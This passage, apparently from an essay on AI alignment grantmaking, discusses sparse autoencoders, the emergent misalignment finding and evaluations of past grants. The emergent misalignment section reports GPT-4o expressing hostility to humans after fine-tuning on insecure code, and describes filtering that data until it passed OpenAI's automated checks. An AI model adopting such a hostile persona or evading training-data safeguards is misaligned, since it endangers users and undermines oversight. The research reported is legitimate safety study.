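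In October 2023 Anthropic reported that an SAE had found thousands of such features in a very small language model. It said the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. The first part of this bold forecast held up well. In May 2024 Anthropic published millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, including some related to deception and flattery. Its researchers could also change the model's behaviour by adjusting a feature, and they briefly let the public talk to a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

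OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained large sparse autoencoders of their own in 2024. By then, three leading companies had judged the technique promising, so backing it required no unusual foresight. A philanthropic funder would have had more influence a few years earlier, when far fewer people were working on interpretability and the donor's reviews had no tag for it.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a test of whether SAEs help to detect harmful intentions in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector had not seen in training. A *linear probe*, a much simpler classifier that learns directly from the model's internal activity, did better. The team lowered the priority of SAE research. Around that time, other researchers also found that simple methods matched or beat SAEs at detecting known concepts and at steering a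 model's behaviour.

Early enthusiasts correctly predicted that sparse autoencoders would find recognisable features in large models, but there was less reason to be confident that those features would make models safer.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the tests used a task that suited rival methods. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it suits cases where researchers already know what they are looking for. An SAE might be more useful for finding problems nobody has thought of. In 2025 Anthropic asked several teams to find an objective that other researchers had hidden in a model, and SAEs were among the tools that helped. The same year, OpenAI used an SAE to find features connected with emergent misalignment, the subject of the next case.

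Google DeepMind also continued some work on SAEs. In December 2025 it released a new collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models so that other researchers could study the models. In 2026 SAEs look like one of several useful ways to explore a model. Their defenders still hope for more, while their critics doubt that the results have justified the effort. Three years is a short time to judge a technique whose main purpose is to find failures that may appear only in future models.

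The people behind this work were again identifiable early. *Concrete Problems* had six authors in 2016. Chris Olah went on to lead Anthropic's interpretability research, Christiano and Amodei worked on the human-preferences paper, and John Schulman and Christiano co-authored OpenAI's 2022 paper. A funder that had backed all six would have supported people behind two of these four cases. But they worked at or close to the leading laboratories, which gave them the computers and colleagues for large experiments, and few of them needed a grant. Their later success could reflect lasting talent, a lasting advantage of position, or both.

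### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that, after extra training on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

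Betley has written that the team was very lucky to find emergent misalignment. In autumn 2024 they had submitted a different paper, about whether models can describe their own behaviour. They could have published it straight away, but they spent more than three months on extra experiments. One of these was left over from earlier work, when it had failed because OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the file of insecure code as harmful.

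Betley tried again. He removed examples with incriminating names and asked GPT-4o to rate how suspicious each remaining example would look to a layman. To keep as much of the data as possible, he searched for the most lenient cutoff that would still pass OpenAI's checks. While trying out the resulting model, he happened to ask how aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a much lower rating than the original model gave itself. He says he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was supposed to be about code.

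A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The researchers then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts it gave a clearly hostile answer. The final version of that question produces a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, asking ten times gives a 40% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, and a 95% chance requires 59 attempts. The effect is also very weak with 2,000 training examples, so slightly stricter checks at OpenAI might have hidden it.

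No reasonable funder could have predicted this sequence of events. Betley himself gave the insecure-code experiment a low priority. But a funder could have supported a group with time to follow up an odd result, and Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, was a plausible person to back. In 2016 the donor described his papers on inferring people's values from their flawed choices as some of the best work on that subject. Emergent misalignment is a different subject, though, so a grant tied closely to his earlier plans would not have paid for it.

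*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a version of the work published in Nature in 2026, states in its supplementary information that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who studied the effect in other models, reported in 2025 that experts surveyed before the result was published had also found it highly unexpected. The survey is better evidence than later recollection because the experts answered before they could have heard about the result.

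Whether an idea will work can also depend on models that don't yet exist when a funder has to choose what to support. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, very little in GPT-3.5 and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. A team that had run the same experiment two years earlier might have found nothing and dropped the idea.

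Nature also published its referees' reports on the paper, which Betley submitted as *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee called the step from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising" and expected the paper to inspire other research on simple ways of corrupting a model through its training data. In the second round of review, the same referee cited a good deal of follow-up work as a further sign of the paper's importance and recommended publication.

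Another referee, who reviewed the paper with a colleague, considered the observation original but of "questionable significance". In the second round this referee argued that the result wasn't surprising, because researchers had shown in 2024 that many models have a single internal direction that controls whether they refuse a request. The referee reasoned that if narrow training could weaken this direction, a model would become less safe on other topics too. The referee also objected to the word "emergent" and wanted an explanation of the effect and some defences against it.

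This argument explains a loss of refusals better than it explains active hostility. The model still refused the napalm request, and the referee's own first report listed the difference from an ordinary jailbreak among the paper's findings. Hindsight may also have made the 2024 discovery look more predictive than it was, since the surveyed experts could have drawn the same conclusion and evidently did not. But the referees disagreed about the paper's value even after seeing the results, so a panel judging a proposal would have been very unlikely to agree.

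One critic said they had long expected training to generalise in strange and unwanted ways, and would have predicted something like emergent misalignment five years earlier. The critic did not claim that anyone had predicted this particular form. A supporter of the paper replied that the form was the interesting part. Theorists had often imagined a misaligned AI as alien and hard to understand, but these models behaved like cartoon villains, apparently because they had learned about such characters from their pretraining text.

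Both of them could be right, because they were talking about different forecasts. Expecting strange generalisation is a good reason to fund experiments on how training generalises, but it doesn't help anyone choose insecure code over hundreds of other training sets. Betley's more favourable referee similarly described the result as one of very many possible findings about which training data lead to which behaviour. The referee also mentioned earlier informal speculation that a model trained to play a good character might slip into playing the opposite one. Such ideas don't seem to have led the experts in the survey to expect this result.

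The size of the effect is also disputed. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, but only about 6% of the time on a longer list fixed in advance. A second critic pointed out that a model trained only to accept harmful requests gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time on the longer list. Later experiments produced stronger effects by training models on bad medical advice, which this critic thought was much closer to the test questions. On this view, bad behaviour spreads quite easily to similar situations, but only weakly from code to conversation.

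The value of the discovery is even less settled than its size. It led quickly to research on what happens inside the affected models and on ways to prevent the problem. In one of these, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training that somebody has asked for the bad behaviour, so that it doesn't learn to behave badly in general. The idea is close to the original experiment with the computer-security class. A leftover experiment that its author nearly abandoned will have been worth far more than most planned projects if such methods prevent serious failures in future systems, but much less if companies would soon have noticed the problem anyway while training their own models.

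## How past alignment grants and research have been judged

Checking the outcome of every grant a funder made in some period is a fairer test of its choices than looking at a few famous results. A few people have tried this with AI safety grants.

### Grants that did better than expected

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants for work on risks from AI and other threats to humanity's future. In 2021, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* examined the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. He left out five because of possible conflicts of interest and graded the other 23 after a quick online search for each recipient.

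| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which disappointed him, although he thought it might be about right for a funder that takes large risks. The biggest uncertainty is the grants in the last row, which lacked information and received more than a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat missing information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that several people had apparently produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

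These grades measure how a grant's results compared with expectations, not how valuable the results were. A grant can beat low expectations and still matter less than one that fell slightly short of a very ambitious goal.

A heavy tail also makes it normal for projects to fall short of expectations. In the log-normal model, a few very large successes pull a project's expected value well above its typical result. At s = 2 and r = 0.5, only 19% of projects do better than an unbiased forecast of their expected value, compared with 41% at s = 0.5. Of the 17 grants with enough information to grade, six (35%) beat expectations. That sample is too small to tell the two cases apart, and a funder that chose well in a very unequal field could easily have a worse-looking record.

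Sempere also observed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. He gave no figures, and his method may explain part of the pattern, because experienced people leave more traces online. If the pattern is real, the fund may have given experience too little weight, since a good forecast would already have taken experience into account. But a funder that relied on experience would favour people who could afford to start working without pay.

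### What the fund and its critics wrote beforehand

The Long-Term Future Fund published its reasons for each grant, so in principle anyone can compare them with the results. In April 2019 it received almost 100 applications and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 recipients and a final total of $875,150. Only about six of the 23 recommendations were for technical alignment research. The others included workshops, forecasting software and a community centre in Moscow. According to *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018), the November 2018 round was much smaller, at $95,500, and the managers chose its grants on a very short timeline.

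In April the managers first chose grants by voting, but some of them thought this favoured grants that everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting. They then let each manager allocate part of the budget at their own discretion, unless another manager vetoed the choice. This added only one grant to the list and removed one. Karnofsky's argument for individual judgement would imply a bigger difference, although these managers had already discussed the applications together.

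Sempere published his full reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. The fund had argued that Miles was the only person it knew in the field who had worked seriously to become good at making videos. His videos had about 20,000 views each at the time, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant as better than expected but noted that its value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which nobody had measured.

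The other was $50,000 for the Moscow centre. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended it, hoped the centre would help talented Russians join groups elsewhere that work on long-term risks, but worried that he knew of no major insight or unusually talented person that had come from it. The organiser said the grant kept the centre going until it could support itself. Sempere judged that the grant had gone as expected, but also said that the case for the centre's impact looked much the same as it had three years earlier, so the grade reflects the centre's survival and doesn't resolve Habryka's doubt.

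Readers criticised some of the April grants as soon as the fund announced them. The most disputed grant was $28,000 for copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific reasoning, to give to contestants at mathematics olympiads. One critic argued that the fund had no evidence to support it and that cheaper books would work better. Another reader counted four grants worth $138,000 that drew unresolved objections from several people. Outsiders can't tell whether the critics were right, because Sempere kept his other grades private to avoid hurting the recipients.

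Other readers objected that the fund favoured people its managers already knew of. Habryka replied that vetting a stranger properly would take at least five more hours per application, and often ten. Without that work, he expected that the average grant for a plan requiring real skill would do more harm than good. If he was right, a lottery with a superficial quality check would be worse than not spending the money.

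Habryka judged one grant recipient's work both before and after it was done. In 2019 he recommended a grant to Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, for research on limiting an AI system's side effects. He thought such work was very unlikely to lead to much progress on the main alignment problems, but supported it because he admired how Turner worked and because researchers he trusted were enthusiastic. In a later report on the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), he wrote that the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. He still disagreed with Turner's choice of directions, but said Turner had found more of interest in them than Habryka had expected.

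This is weak evidence for backing people over projects. The same man made both judgements, and he praised insight, which may or may not make AI systems safer.

The 2023 report also describes a grant whose apparent value changed although the project kept doing well. Linchuan Zhang had been unsure about recommending $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events, but later felt very good about it. By June 2023 he was more confused about the grant's value. Manifold was still performing at least as well as he had expected, but money for such projects had become scarcer, so the $200,000 seemed a bigger sacrifice.

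### Which grants hold most of the value

To know whether it found any hits, a funder has to compare its grants with each other, not with expectations. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers to compare nine grants. He chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who knew something about AI safety. They estimated how much difference each grant had made, compared with Open Philanthropy not funding it.

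The researchers worked in several steps.

1. They compared grants in pairs, stating how many times more valuable one was than the other, and a program turned the answers into a single scale.
2. They sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.
3. They looked at both sets of estimates and gave a best guess.
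4. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates.

Many of the researchers attributed most of the value to a single grant and rated several others as close to worthless. One attributed 71% of the total to a grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford and 21% to the runner-up. Nine projects drawn from a log-normal distribution with s = 2 would typically have about 60% of their value in the best one, so this researcher's estimates were at least as unequal as the model's heavy-tailed case. Grant size doesn't explain the inequality, since the Oxford grant was about $430,000 and two others were more than $1.1 million each. The Oxford grant funded AI governance research, so it is not evidence that technical alignment research produces hits.

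The estimates were much less stable than this pattern suggests. Each researcher used two methods to give ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and in many cases a researcher's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. Researchers whose estimates depend that much on how the question is asked can't be very sure which grant was the most valuable.

After the discussion, the six researchers' ranges mostly overlapped, but this is only weak evidence that they agreed. On a scale where the grants shared about 100 units of value, the final ranges for the Oxford grant included 48 to 90, −16 to 54, and 0.1 to 1,000. The last would overlap with almost any positive estimate, and the second includes the possibility that the grant did harm.

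The discussion may also have spread one person's errors to the others. Sempere had included some of his own opinions in the briefing he gave everyone, and later regretted doing so. He considers the agreement weak evidence of accuracy, and suggests asking a separate group to repeat the exercise. In the NIH experiment, discussion also produced agreement within panels, but not between them.

Sempere also tried to estimate the value of the Oxford group directly. He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain if it happens at all, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it if it is built there. He guessed that the group had raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%, mainly because its leader had later taken a senior governance job at DeepMind.

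Sempere estimated a 0.08% reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but his figures multiply to 0.16%. When he replaced them with ranges, the estimate rose to 0.52%. Because he made the calculation explicit, other people can at least find the mistakes and see which guess matters most. That guess is the five-point improvement, which is based on one person's career.

### How far judges disagree

Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022) used paired comparisons to value 15 pieces of writing, which ranged from an online forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Most were not about alignment. Six researchers from the effective altruism movement each spent an hour or two making the comparisons. Four of them also took part in the exercise on Open Philanthropy's grants, so the two results are not independent.

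The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. One thought the best work was about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, a difference of 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Another put the difference at 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about four trillion. The average was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

The disagreement about how far apart the works are in value would matter a great deal to a funder. If the 15 works were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the best one would hold most of their total value under either range. But it would take 29 works like the fifth-best to equal the best with the narrower range, and about 4,000 with the wider one. A funder who accepted the narrower range might reasonably pay for a lot of good, ordinary research, nearly all of which would be negligible to a funder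 who accepted the wider one.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. One judged a work to be twice as valuable as a second, which was 100 times as valuable as a third, which was twice as valuable as a fourth. The first should then be worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but when he compared them directly, he said 33 times. Another researcher took particular care to be consistent, yet two chains of comparisons between the same pair of works gave ratios of 10 and 50,000.

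Sempere had hoped to use the combined estimates as a unit for valuing research, but gave up the idea after seeing how inconsistent they were. The researchers had little time, and some were unsure what "value" meant. He also deliberately chose very different works, so the ranges exaggerate how much typical grants differ. If the 15 works had been a random sample from a log-normal distribution, even the narrowest range would imply an s of about 3.4, which is higher than the figure for patent royalties.

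The two exercises are good evidence that these judges believe value is heavy-tailed, but much weaker evidence that it is, since people who have absorbed the idea of hits-based giving may spread out their estimates to match it. If judges can't agree on how much better one finished work is than another, nobody can say with confidence which works produced most of the value, even in hindsight.

Noisy judgements also make forecasters look worse than they are. Suppose two judges' ratings of finished projects correlate at 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. If a panel's forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the projects' true value, they will correlate at only 0.35 with either judge's ratings. Averaging the ratings of several independent judges would recover some of the difference.

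Grantmakers' opinions about people vary widely too. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked a blog's readers with experience in AI alignment to compare different uses of money, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. In the median answer, one additional technical alignment researcher was worth the same as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker, but the answers ranged widely.

One commenter thought the survey's description of an exceptional researcher could fit people whose impact differed by a factor of 10,000 or more. If so, a single price for a researcher is hard to interpret. At s = 2, the average researcher is worth 7.4 times as much as the median one, so respondents who otherwise agreed could give very different answers depending on whether they were pricing the average or the median researcher.

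### People who changed course

The blog Astral Codex Ten spent about $3 million on two rounds of grants, announced in late 2021 and early 2024, for projects in many fields. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* follows 73 projects, mostly through reports from the recipients, and shows how their plans changed.

Several of the funder's results in AI safety came from people it had funded to do something else. A team building software to check drug trial designs switched to AI safety after GPT-4 appeared, and some of its members later worked on interpretability at Anthropic. A candidate who lost an election now works at an AI policy think tank. No forecast about drug trials or the election would have predicted these outcomes, although a funder might have recognised that the people were able.

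The start-ups' value was concentrated in a few companies. About a fifth of the projects were trying to become companies, and only three were known to be worth more than $1 million. Together they were worth roughly $50 million, much of it from one company.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also looked for signs that would have predicted success. People with conventional credentials usually did better than small, informal start-ups, though Manifold was an exception. Clear writing in the application and fast work were good signs. When he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off, his doubt was almost always right. He drew these lessons in hindsight from funded projects, so they need testing on new applications. He found the science grants hardest to judge, because a published paper doesn't show whether anything useful changed.

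The MATS fellowship, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, is collecting data that could test such signs within the field. MATS (2026) reports that it takes about 120 fellows per cohort and that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the applications of three earlier cohorts with mentors' ratings of the fellows' work. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses 584 records of fellows' later publications. MATS expected applications to predict publications only weakly, because mentors, projects and later jobs also affect what fellows publish.

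MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* notes that references from AI safety organisations were the strongest sign that an applicant would reach the final ranking. This result is evidence of what selectors trust, and MATS treats whether such references predict good work as a separate question. The choice of outcome measure also matters. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* warns against using the programme's review scores as a close substitute for mentors' ratings.

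Even a careful analysis of fellows will understate how well selection works, because it covers only the applicants who were selected, a problem known as range restriction. If scores correlated at 0.5 with performance among all 2,200 applicants, the correlation among the top 120 would be only about 0.2.

In the discussion of the grantmaking survey, someone from MATS said that fellows' contributions had repeatedly been better or worse than staff expected, even after staff had reviewed the fellows' research plans. Mentors also rarely competed for the same top applicants. The mentors may have wanted different skills, so this is weaker evidence of disagreement about quality than two committees ranking the same papers differently.

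MATS may have had some hits. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one former fellow said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. If Apollo turns out to be very valuable, it could outweigh most of the publications MATS counts. But the claim comes from someone who benefited from the programme, and it doesn't show whether the people who selected the fellow expected such an outcome.

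### A record that could test forecasts

In 2017, Peter Hurford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed comparing large foundations that made risky bets with ones that preferred proven methods. He and a colleague planned to rank 40 past grants without knowing which kind of foundation had made them. He offered $2,000 for the research, but by August the project had stalled because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the rest usually had none from before 2000.

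A funder that wants to avoid this problem has to start keeping records before it makes its decisions.

| What to record | When | What the funder can then test |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's score for every application | Before reviewers confer | How much reviewers disagree, and whether scores predict results among all applicants |
| Forecasts with probabilities and dates, including the chance of harm | Before the decision, then sealed | Whether anyone foresaw the result, without relying on memory |
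| Results for funded and rejected applicants | After two, five and ten years | How many hits the funder missed |
| Estimates of value from several judges who don't know the scores | At the same dates | Whether poor forecasts or noisy judges explain a low correlation |

The forecasts should be specific enough for somebody else to check, such as a 15% chance that a leading AI company adopts the method within five years, rather than "this could be influential". Reviewers should also estimate how valuable the work would be if it succeeded, because judging projects only by their probability of success would favour the typical project.

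The Alignment Project, run by Britain's AI Security Institute with governments, companies and charities, is large enough to try this. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round with more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. They shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a board. Sixty projects won funding. The programme totals £27 million.

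If UK AISI followed only the 60 funded projects, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between scores and results only if the correlation was at least 0.36. Adding the 41 rejected finalists would lower that minimum to 0.28, and following all 800 applications would lower it to 0.1. All 800 applications would also include eight projects in the top 1%, so UK AISI could see how many of those its staff had rejected. Eight is too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely, but enough to notice if staff had rejected nearly all of them.

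Following all the applicants would be feasible. Sempere's exercise on the nine Open Philanthropy grants took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours per grant in total, across everyone involved. At that rate, 800 applications would take one person one to two years. Rejected proposals would probably take longer, because Sempere's judges already knew something about the grants they were rating. Judges would also have to compare very different projects. The winners include a training method with more predictable results, a theory of incentives for AI systems by two leading economists, and an attempt to build an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals.

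The Long-Term Future Fund could run a similar test on its own past decisions, because it rated applications numerically. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it accepted 37% of applications and paid 327 grants. When money became scarce in late 2022, it raised its standard. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. If the ratings predict how grants turn out, those grants should have turned out worse than the others.

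Rejected applicants' results are harder to interpret than those of funded ones. Some will drop their projects for lack of money, which isn't evidence about the quality of their ideas. Others will find another funder and succeed. The first funder then missed a good project, but its refusal may have done little harm because the work happened anyway. The follow-up should therefore record who else paid for the work. Choosing which applications to fund by lottery among those close to the cutoff would show more directly what the funder's own money achieves.

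UK AISI has already chosen the Alignment Project's first 60 grants, so it is too late to collect sealed forecasts for them, but it could still use the reviewers' original scores. It planned to open another round in summer 2026, and could ask reviewers for forecasts before choosing the winners.
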